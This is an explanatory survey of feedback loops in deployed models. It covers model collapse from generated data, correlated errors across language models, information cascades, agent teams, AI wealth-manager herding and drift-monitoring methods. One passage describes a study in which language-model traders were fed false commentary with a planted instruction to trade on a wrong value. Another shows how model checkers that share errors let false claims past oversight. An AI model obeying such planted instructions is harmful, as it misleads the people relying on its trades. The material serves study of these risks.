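Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit in three settings. In one, half of the pictures given to an image classifier showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of new labels and by 0.3 percentage points when it supplied 50%. Its accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the bias.

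Another model labelled who was doing what in photographs. For activities that the data associated mainly with women, 70% of the human labels were female, but 90% of the first model's labels were. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when 50% did. Extra human labels made little difference because δ was so large.

The third test used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences, again with 1,000 human and 4,000 model examples per round. The human text averaged 0.1 quotation marks per completion, and a higher average was a sign of repetitive output. The average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model chose its words partly at random, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The beam search result exceeded the limit, which after 12 rounds was about 4.6 above the human average.

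Taori and Hashimoto then overtrained the beam-search model to make it reproduce the mix in its training data more closely. This cut the final average from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model copied more of its training data.

The theory also assumes that human behaviour and the human share of new data stay constant. If insurers gradually let software tag more of their claims, the multiplier rises even if the tagger gets no worse.

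### Replacing real data or adding to it

Most research on this kind of loop concerns generative models, which produce whole new examples as well as labels. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to "model collapse" in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). Zhang and colleagues summarise that paper as showing that indiscriminate training on generated data can cause irreversible defects and make rare cases disappear. For example, if one claim in 1,000 involves lightning, a random sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample with none may never generate a lightning claim, and then neither will later models trained only on its output.

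Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. For example, suppose a model estimates the average cost of a repair from 100 real invoices, with a standard error of $100. It generates 100 invoices, the next model learns only from those, and so on. Each model adds new sampling error, so the 25th model's standard error is $500. If each model instead learns from all the invoices so far, each new batch has less influence than the one before, and the standard error never exceeds about $128. Using 25 batches of real invoices would have reduced it to $20, so the generated invoices do little harm but add no information.

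Accumulating data is less effective against a consistent bias. If each model overstates costs by δ compared with its training data, and no new real invoices arrive, the tenth model's bias is 2.9δ and the hundredth's is 5.2δ. The bias keeps growing, though more slowly with each model. To limit it, the operator needs a continuing supply of real data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) accepts both sides of the 2024 exchange: collapse is inevitable if models train only on generated data, and accumulating real data can mitigate it. But researchers still disagree about how much generated data is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving.

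This is a much milder failure than becoming useless. Suppose 0.1% of claims have tags from a model that overstates burst pipes by 20 points. The resulting bias is only 0.02 points, but it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. At about six million claims, the sampling error is equally small, so adding more data with the same mixture brings little benefit. A developer of a very large model might care about this, but an insurer with 50,000 claims would not notice it.

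### Who learns from whom

The share of real data in a model's own training set can be a poor guide when models learn from one another. Wu and colleagues represent a market of such models as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. They say a model collapses if its error, compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, grows without limit over many rounds.

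A model provably collapses if it belongs to a group of models that no data from a stable source reaches, or if it learns from such a group, directly or through other models. A stable source is either real data or a model that no longer changes. Suppose three insurers train their taggers only on one another's tags, while a fourth trains its tagger on 90% staff tags and 10% tags from one of the three. All four taggers collapse. The fourth collapses despite its staff tags because the error in the other 10% of its data keeps growing.

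On the other hand, a model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if everything it learns from traces back to stable sources.

A small change in the network can therefore affect every model in it. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, four models learn directly or indirectly from a fifth, which trained on real data once and then stopped changing. None of them collapses. If the fifth model starts retraining on the output of one of the other four, all five collapse, including one that also receives fresh real data. In simulations with simple statistical models, errors in the original network stayed below five times the real-data level. After the change, the largest error was more than 80 times that level by round 50. Image generators, which the proofs don't cover, showed the same pattern.

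The share of real data still affects how quickly the damage appears. If the squared error of the three isolated taggers reached 50 times the real-data level, the fourth tagger's would be about 1.5 times the real-data level, because an error with a weight of 10% contributes 1% of its square. The theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds in which each model replaces its training data, but an insurer might rebuild its tagger long before then.

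### Two models and the people who choose between their outputs

People often filter generated data before a model learns from it, for instance by picking the best of several images. Earlier research found that such curation steadily improves how well an isolated model matches users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this still holds when two models train on each other's curated outputs.

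They first proved that the pair has a unique stable point, and that retraining reaches it, if both models use enough real data. For two models with the same properties, the main condition in their proof simplifies to

generated share < 1 / (2(1 + R)(1 + β/γ))

Here β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss, as in the theory of performative prediction. R measures how strongly outputs respond to changes in a model's inputs and parameters, and it rises with the number of outputs people choose between. Because β is never smaller than γ, more than 75% of the data must be real rather than generated. If R is 1 and β equals γ, more than 87.5% must be real.

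This condition, like the one for a single model, covers the worst case. In the experiments, two image generators settled with only 50% real data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that when the share of real data is above the required level, generated data affects users' satisfaction at most in proportion to its share.

The models can reach a stable point even if curation hasn't helped. Suppose one model writes product descriptions and another makes images from them, and each trains on the other's output. In each round, sellers pick descriptions that are one point more accurate but one point less detailed. Half of the lost detail carries over to the next round, and each lost point of detail then lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

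| Round | Change in detail | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −0.2 |
| Final level | −2 | −0.6 |

Although the sellers always prefer accuracy, they end up with less of it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this reversal with a similar example, but the loop in theirs has a gain of about −1.64, so retraining would move away from the stable point they analyse. The loop in the table converges and still shows the reversal, so the reversal doesn't depend on that instability.

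Their experiment with the image generators found the same effect. Curators of one model preferred warm colours and curators of the other preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images made its output warmer as long as no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In one setting with a higher share, the extra curation made its output less warm. Zhang and colleagues chose conflicting preferences deliberately and describe the experiments as stress tests, so the results show that curation can backfire but not how often it does.

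Ordinary tests may also miss the other model's influence. When Zhang and colleagues trained a summarising model and a paraphrasing model entirely on each other's data, each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but it behaved differently on the other model's texts. A developer who tested each model only on its intended task would not have seen this change.

### Learning with no human labels at all

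Ariosto, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous and Collective Learning in a Minimal Agent-Environment Model*, examine the extreme case where nobody supplies correct labels. In their model, first released in 2025, each agent starts with a random rule for telling two overlapping groups apart. It receives fresh data points from both groups, labels them and retrains on its own labels. A penalty on large parameters favours simple rules.

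An agent that starts with a random rule can learn to separate the groups. The rule agrees very slightly with the true grouping, and if the loop gain is above 1, retraining amplifies that agreement, just as it can amplify an error.

Agents can also pool their labels, with each one retraining on labels from T others. With a very strong penalty, learning can start if the spread of each group, σ, satisfies

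σ² < 1 / (√(π/(2α) + 1/T) − 1)

The distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them is 1, and α is the number of data points per feature. When α is 1, a single agent can learn at spreads up to about 1.29. Pooling labels from four agents raises this limit to 1.69, and a very large pool raises it to 1.99. Pooling helps because the agents' random errors partly cancel out, while their weak agreement with the true grouping remains.

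Pooling can also prevent learning. When the groups are easy to tell apart and the penalty is weak, a lone agent succeeds because its own labels follow one consistent rule. Pooled agents that start with unrelated rules give one another contradictory labels, which no simple rule can fit. A pool may still succeed if its agents start with some information about the groups.

Even here the agents depend on outside data, because the data points don't come from any model. The method also relies on the groups in the data matching the distinction that matters. Taggers that learned this way might separate burst pipes from slow leaks, but they would be as likely to swap the two names as to get them right, so staff would still have to label a few claims to show which group was which.

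## Whether combining agents' outputs cancels their errors

Pooling labels from several agents helps when their random errors partly cancel. Operators rely on the same effect when they average several models' estimates, let the models vote or have one model check another. How much error disappears depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose an insurer asks n models to estimate the cost of a car repair. Each model's error has a variance of s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The error of the average then has a variance of

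s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n models' outputs divides the variance of the models' own parts by n but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

If each model is typically off by 10% and their errors are independent, the average of ten models is typically off by about 3.2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by 8%, and adding more models can't bring that below 7.7%. Averaging over comparable homes reduced errors in the home-value loop because the errors in different homes' estimates were largely unrelated.

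The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If all ten models also overstate every repair by 5%, their average will too, however low the correlation is.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or closely related ones. Two lenders that use the same scoring model make the same mistakes. Models with different names can also share a vendor, an architecture or training data, including text that other models generated.

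Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

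Some of this agreement may be harmless. When the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which would also help explain why accurate models agree more.

Kim and colleagues simulated how correlated errors could affect job applicants when several firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

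Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, also found correlated behaviour in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and studied the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and fair value did not explain. That part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which would reduce the typical size of the unexplained part by at most about 30%. More capable models again behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference to how alike they were.

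Similar behaviour can be useful if the models are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, prices followed fair value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same false commentary, in which the displayed fair value was said to be 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment tested the models' resistance to manipulation more than their tendency to make ordinary errors.

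### Votes and second opinions

Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used correlation to work out how many independent votes a panel of n models is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6.

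The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. However, people often disagree about such sentences too, so some of the answers counted as mistakes were minority opinions.

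An average correlation doesn't show how often every model fails at once. Three models might each misjudge 10 of 100 insurance claims, with any two sharing 2 mistakes. If all three share the same 2 mistakes, no model gets those claims right, and a majority vote is wrong on only those 2. If each pair shares a different 2, every claim has at least one model that judges it correctly, but a majority vote is wrong on 6. The correlations between the models are the same in both cases.

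*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that a vote, or a program that sends each question to one model, can only return an answer that some model gave. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no such method can be right more than 95% of the time. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%. Programs graded the answers, so an error in the answer key would have counted as a failure by all 67 models.

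This ceiling does not apply to averages of numbers. If a repair costs $1,000, estimates of $900 and $1,100 are both wrong, but their average is correct.

When one model checks another, operators often choose a checker from a different developer, expecting it to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much this helps. If two models accept false claims at rates of p₁ and p₂, and those errors have a correlation of r, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

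p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 13% of false claims get past both. Using a checker that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%. But if that checker accepts 35% of false claims, 14% get past both.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models. When they used the models' internal activations to judge claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It is therefore at least as important to consider a checker's accuracy as its model family.

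An operator can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer by asking both models about a statement and its opposite. If both accept "this repair costs more than that one" and also "this repair costs less", both must be wrong about at least one of them. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

### When agents follow earlier decisions

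Agents with independent evidence can still make the same mistake if they see each other's decisions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation where an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

In a hypothetical example, lenders assess the same applicant one after another. The applicant is equally likely to be a good or a bad risk, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Each lender has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If the overall evidence for and against the applicant is equal, the lender follows its own evidence.

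If the first two lenders refuse, the third refuses even if its own evidence is favourable, because the two earlier refusals outweigh it. The fourth lender therefore can't infer the third's evidence from its refusal, so it is in the same position as the third, as is every later lender.

If the first two lenders disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start afresh. Each such pair has a 49% chance of agreeing correctly and a 9% chance of agreeing wrongly. A cascade has therefore begun by the tenth lender in almost 99% of cases. About 16% of cascades are wrong, which is better than one lender's error rate of 30%, but a majority of 101 lenders that judged separately would be wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000.

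In the standard theory, a cascade is sure to begin after a finite time. According to *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014), the shared belief then stops changing and nobody learns anything more from others' decisions.

In lending, unlike in this theory, defaults can end a cascade of wrong approvals, though wrong refusals still go uncorrected. Yet a cascade is based on little more evidence than two lenders had, so a few lenders could reverse it by publishing their evidence.

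### When a chain of agents approaches the right answer

A chain can do much better if its agents pass on numerical estimates and can check them against real outcomes. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each see some features of a case and the previous agent's prediction. Each agent fits the best linear formula for predicting the true outcomes from those inputs alone.

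For example, suppose agents are predicting people's incomes. Income and living costs are unrelated and have the same variance. The first agent sees only living costs, which don't help it predict income, so it predicts the average. The second sees how much money is left after costs, which lets it halve the average squared error. The third sees living costs and the second agent's prediction, and from these it can calculate income exactly.

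Bateni and colleagues measure excess error, which is how much worse an agent's prediction is than the best linear prediction from all the features. They prove that if the agents in every block of M consecutive agents together have access to all the features, each block multiplies the excess error by at most a factor below 1 that is fixed for a given problem. The excess error therefore shrinks geometrically. If the factor is 0.8, at most 11% of it remains after ten blocks.

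However, the factor can be very close to 1. When it takes M agents to cover all the features, for every M from 8 upwards, there are problems in which the error stays above a fixed level for the first M² agents (100 agents if M is 10). In longer chains, the worst-case error falls only in inverse proportion to the chain's length.

The theorem also assumes that every agent has access to the true outcomes, which the lenders in a cascade lack. Each agent is assumed to know exactly how features and outcomes are related in its own inputs, with no sampling error or selective labels. The chain therefore succeeds by using outside data at every step, and the theorem doesn't show that agents can correct one another without it.

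### Teams of language-model agents

Real teams divide tasks, exchange messages and use tools, so their errors are harder to analyse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 configurations across six sets of tasks and three model families.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a central checker by a factor of 4.4. These trace-level figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the records of the agents' steps. The paper puts task-level amplification, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

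The single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have a task-level figure of only 1.9. The 17.2 therefore cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column of the table gives the task-level figure for each arrangement, calculated from the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Task-level amplification |
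|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central checker | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Central checker and messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

There are other reasons to be careful with the trace-level figures. Kim, Gu and colleagues use one figure per arrangement for all six sets of tasks, so the figures can't show which tasks cause problems. In their statistical analysis, the figure had no significant effect of its own on success. The paper also counts no coordination failures among independent agents, which exchange no messages, so it is unclear what the figure of 17.2 for those agents represents.

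The system joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so their results do not show that voting fails. The agents also had to share roughly the same total budget that the single agent had to itself.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a central checker reduced the failure rate from 65% to 37%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, it raised the failure rate from 43% to 72%, because each step depended on the one before and dividing the work mostly added messages.

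### Agents with conflicting objectives

Agents can also disagree because they have different objectives, and then further discussion may not bring them closer to the right answer. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses two agents that take turns revising an answer, each moving the answer a small step towards its own target.

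When two agents adjust a single number, such as an insurance premium, it settles at a weighted average of their targets. Suppose a policy costs $500, and a risk agent aims for that amount while a sales agent aims for $400. If both respond equally strongly, the premium settles at about $450. If the sales agent responds three times as strongly, it settles at about $425. In both cases the premium is too low, and more rounds would not correct it.

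When the answer has several parts, each agent comes closest to its target on the parts where it responds more strongly than the other. Cosentino and colleagues also show that one agent's instructions can be designed so that the agent reaches its target exactly while the other still misses its own. Experiments with small trained models and with GPT-5-mini agreed with the theory, but they used simple regression problems, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a real negotiation.

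### AI wealth managers that sell at the same time

A financial market combines agents' decisions even if nobody intends it to, because prices respond to their total buying and selling. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) modelled AI agents that manage clients' investments in 20 large US stocks. Each agent forms a view of the stocks, chooses a portfolio, applies automatic risk rules and trades. Its trades move prices, which then feed into every agent's risk rules.

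One provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, the combined views of any number of clients' agents are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Even perfect diversity among providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different providers' models also tend to agree.

Shared views nevertheless cause little market-wide selling in the model. An agent that turns against one stock usually buys others, so agents with the same views crowd into some stocks and out of others. Their risk rules make them sell the whole market at once. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Clients also consult their agents more after large price moves, which speeds up trading.

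Agents that share a model sell at the same time when that model becomes wrongly pessimistic. Kohli simulated a five-day false signal that reached only one provider's customers. The signal lowered the market by 1.05% when that provider served about 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when the provider was one of ten with equal shares. When the same signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many providers there were.

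The next table shows how well different remedies work against ordinary market-wide selling. It measures the five-day fall caused by the agents, using the size of fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. In the main simulations, this was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the extreme five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% |
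| Large random variations in agents' views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading when their total volume is high | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Spreading trades, limiting volume and varying settings together | −63% |

The three remedies together had no measurable cost for clients, and the volume limit applied on only 0.7% of days. Varying the settings worked best against rules that respond to volatility, because the agents no longer all reacted at the same level. Spreading out the trades worked better against rules that respond to losses.

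Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the three remedies, they deepened it by an estimated 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. In 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached the bottom.

The simulated agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, although Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar the agents' views are. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) instead tests language models in three simplified financial settings, and considers whether credible commitments between agents can stabilise them. Kohli's model also leaves out professional traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. These traders could soften a fall in prices by buying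 what the agents sell, or deepen it by selling first.

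## Monitoring: what drift statistics miss and randomised tests reveal

Most operators monitor their models with statistics from their own records, which show whether the model's inputs or errors have changed. These statistics can detect ordinary drift, but an error in a closed loop may leave all of them looking normal. Tests that randomise some of a system's outputs can detect the feedback itself, although a firm acting alone can run only some of these tests.

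### The usual monitors

Lenders commonly check a model's inputs with the population stability index (PSI), which compares current applicants with those in the data used to build the model. The lender sorts applicants into bands, for example by credit score. If q is a band's share of applicants at development and p is its share now, then

PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reviews this rule.

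Suppose a rival has started taking some of a lender's best applicants.

| Credit score | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 600–659 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 660–719 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 720 and above | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.064 |

The index stays below 0.1, even though the share of applicants with scores below 600 has grown by half.

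The rule of thumb also ignores sample size, which affects how large the index gets by chance. Ordinary significance tests do account for sample size, but in large samples they flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues with 100,000 customers at each date, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The PSI would be about 0.0001, and the change is too small to justify rebuilding a model, but a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%.

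The PSI's advantage is speed, because it needs only applications and not outcomes. Lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so they have to wait a year to compare forecasts with results. Calibration by score band makes this comparison separately for each band:

calibration gap = actual default rate − average forecast

If a risk band has 100 customers and a forecast default rate of 5%, the standard error of the observed rate is 2.2 percentage points, so even a true rate of 8% could easily go unnoticed. With 2,500 customers, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Insurers must wait at least a year for complete results on a one-year policy, because a customer can make a claim on the last day, and some liability claims take years to settle.

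Sequential tests check results as they arrive. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, S, and updates it after each case:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + e − p₀ − δ)

Here e is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, λ. If the error rate rises by Δ, the alarm comes after about λ/(Δ − δ) cases. With a threshold of 25 and a tolerance of one percentage point, a rise of 11 points takes about 250 cases to detect and a rise of 3 points takes about 1,250.

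Another popular method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain. It needs about four times as many cases to detect a rise half as large.

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, point out that monitoring a model's errors in this way assumes each outcome arrives before the next prediction. This is nearly true for a seller that knows within minutes whether a product sold. For a lender, the 250 cases that trigger the alarm would be loans made a year earlier, and the lender would have kept using the faulty model in the meantime.

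### Why a closed loop can look healthy

The lender in the underwriting example refused everyone in Group B because it expected 85% of them to repay, when 95% would have. If the same mix of people applies every year, the PSI is zero. The CUSUM and the calibration check use only approved applicants, who repay as forecast. All three monitors would give the same results if the estimate for Group B were correct, so the lender could discover the error only by approving some of the group.

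Retraining can also hide a gradual change. Suppose the lender in the PSI table refits its model and uses the current applicants as its new baseline. The rival then takes more good applicants, and the shares change from 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The new PSI is 0.060, which again means no substantial change. Against the original baseline it would be 0.248, just below the threshold for a substantial change. Comparing against the first baseline as well as the latest one is easy and would reveal the trend.

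The loop can even improve measured accuracy. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, those with higher predicted repayment got better terms, and the groups' repayment rates moved from 70% and 30% to 75% and 25%. A model that predicts repayment for the first group and default for the second goes from 70% to 75% accurate, and the average squared error of its forecasts falls from 0.21 to 0.1875. Yet the lender knows no more about its borrowers, and more of the weaker group default. Home-value estimates can likewise appear more accurate because they influence sale prices.

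A test for rising errors won't raise an alarm in such a case. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a sequential test that works even when outcomes arrive late and limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how often the operator checks. By design, it treats any shift that lowers the measured error as benign. This avoids unnecessary investigations when drift comes from outside, but it also means the test misses self-fulfilling predictions.

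Good calibration doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If doctors used the forecasts to choose treatments that helped, fewer patients would have bad outcomes than the model had forecast. Perfect calibration in both periods therefore means that using the model changed nothing. A hospital that withdrew every model whose calibration got worse might withdraw the ones that helped. The paper also shows that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk after deployment.

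Monitoring can also miss changes when a model updates itself after every case. Minato and colleagues simulated sudden changes in the data and applied a CUSUM test to the errors of an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that keeps learning. With a threshold of 25, the test missed about 8% of changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. After the larger changes, the model adapted so quickly that too few errors accumulated to trigger the alarm.

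This blind spot matters if the operator wants to know when something has changed, such as a rival replacing its pricing algorithm. A non-adaptive version of the model produced lasting errors, and the test missed none of the large changes. But that version was about 24 points less accurate after the largest changes, so an operator might prefer to run it only as a reference beside the adaptive model. ADWIN also largely avoided the problem when it checked every case. Most of these results come from synthetic data, and the blind spot did not appear in bank fraud data, where changes in the error rate were close to zero.

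### An alarm does not identify the cause

Suppose a lender's monitors give an alarm because default rates have risen. The cause may be a recession, a rival taking the best applicants, the lender's own higher interest rates, or a fault that has corrupted its income data. The monitors could give the same reading in all four cases, but each calls for a different response. If the lender's interest rates are the cause, retraining its model would raise its risk estimates and lead it to charge even more.

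Another firm can also change a model's inputs without changing the borrowers. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit inquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit to decide who should receive its advertisements. These checks add one inquiry to each person's record, so the scorecard rates some people as riskier even though their ability to repay hasn't changed. The PSI would show that inquiries had increased but not why.

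In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. Their running example is a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because customers have lost interest or because the software failed to match them with their listening records.

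One study compared two standard ways of estimating a model's current performance, scored from 0 to 1, before the true outcomes are known. The method that assumes the population has changed was off by 0.01 when it had, but by 0.16 when there was a data fault instead. The method that assumes a data fault was off by 0.05 when there was one, but by 0.41 when customers' behaviour had changed.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. On LendingClub loans with simulated faults, this method estimated the model's accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points on average. Estimates that assumed no change were off by 7 to 9 points on average. The method did not do best on every measure, and it requires records that show which part of the software failed.

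*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether a model has lost much accuracy in any subgroup, and whether the cause is a change in the subgroup's inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the process that generates the data has changed. It also shows that if an unrecorded influence changes, one can't tell from the data alone that the true causes still work as before.

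Neither approach tests whether the deployed model caused the change. The word "endogenous" can mislead here, because Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous drift" for any change in how one variable affects another, whereas Fybish and Susnjak use "endogenous" for shifts caused by a model's own deployment. To find out whether its model is responsible, an operator usually has to change the model's output and observe what happens.

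### Adding noise and checking whether it returns

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed a simple way to do this. The operator adds small random numbers to a model's predictions and tests whether they affect the model's later predictions. In the simplest version, it takes three steps:

1. The model makes a prediction for each case. The operator adds a different random number, the noise, to each one and uses the result in the live system.
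2. In the next period, the model makes new predictions for the same cases. The operator records them before adding any more noise.
3. The operator regresses the new predictions on the old noise. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the noise.

Without feedback, the noise cannot influence later predictions, so the true slope is zero. If the slope is 0.1, raising a prediction by 10 points raises the next one by 1 point. When one trip around the loop takes one period, the slope estimates the loop gain. The noise must be random because a case with a high prediction today will usually have a high one tomorrow even without feedback.

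The operator can detect feedback without knowing how it travels. If profnath had added an extra dollar to its price for the book about flies, bordeebook's price would have risen by about $1.27, and profnath's next price by about as much. A noise test would have found a gain above 1 even if profnath had not known about bordeebook. To find the route, the operator can also regress each of the model's inputs on the noise.

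Weak feedback takes many cases to detect. If σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the new predictions, s that of the noise and n the number of cases, the standard error of the slope is σ/(s√n). An operator that tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a slope of β needs

n = 7.85 × σ² / (s² × β²)

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the test level and the desired chance of detection.

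| Spread of the noise | Unexplained spread of new predictions | Feedback slope | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 points | 0.1 | 78,000 |
| 2 points | 10 points | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 5 points | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 1 point | 10 points | 0.5 | 3,100 |

The second column is the spread that remains after accounting for each case's previous prediction. Without this adjustment, the test in the first row would need 314,000 cases instead of 78,000 if the new predictions had a total spread of 20 points.

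The slope after one round can be misleading when several agents respond to one another. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that two agents each retain 0.6 of their own error and pick up 0.5 of the other's. If the first agent adds noise once, the slope of its later outputs on that noise is 0.60 after one round, 0.61 after two, 0.67 after three and 0.73 after four. An operator that stopped after one round would conclude that errors shrink by 40% each round, when an error shared by both agents grows by 10%. With the noise and spread from the first row of the table, confirming the rise from 0.60 to 0.73 would take roughly 90,000 cases.

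Feedback is often uneven. A lender's approval threshold, for example, can make a one-point change in a score matter a lot for some applicants and not at all for others. The full method therefore fits a curve instead of a straight line. It estimates the average new prediction for each level of the old one, then uses the noise to explain the differences from that average. It can't measure feedback that shifts every prediction equally, because it compares only larger and smaller predictions. Wager and colleagues therefore set the average feedback to zero.

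### The search-engine pilot

They tried the method on a classifier used in a search engine. Its operators were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this could create harmful loops.

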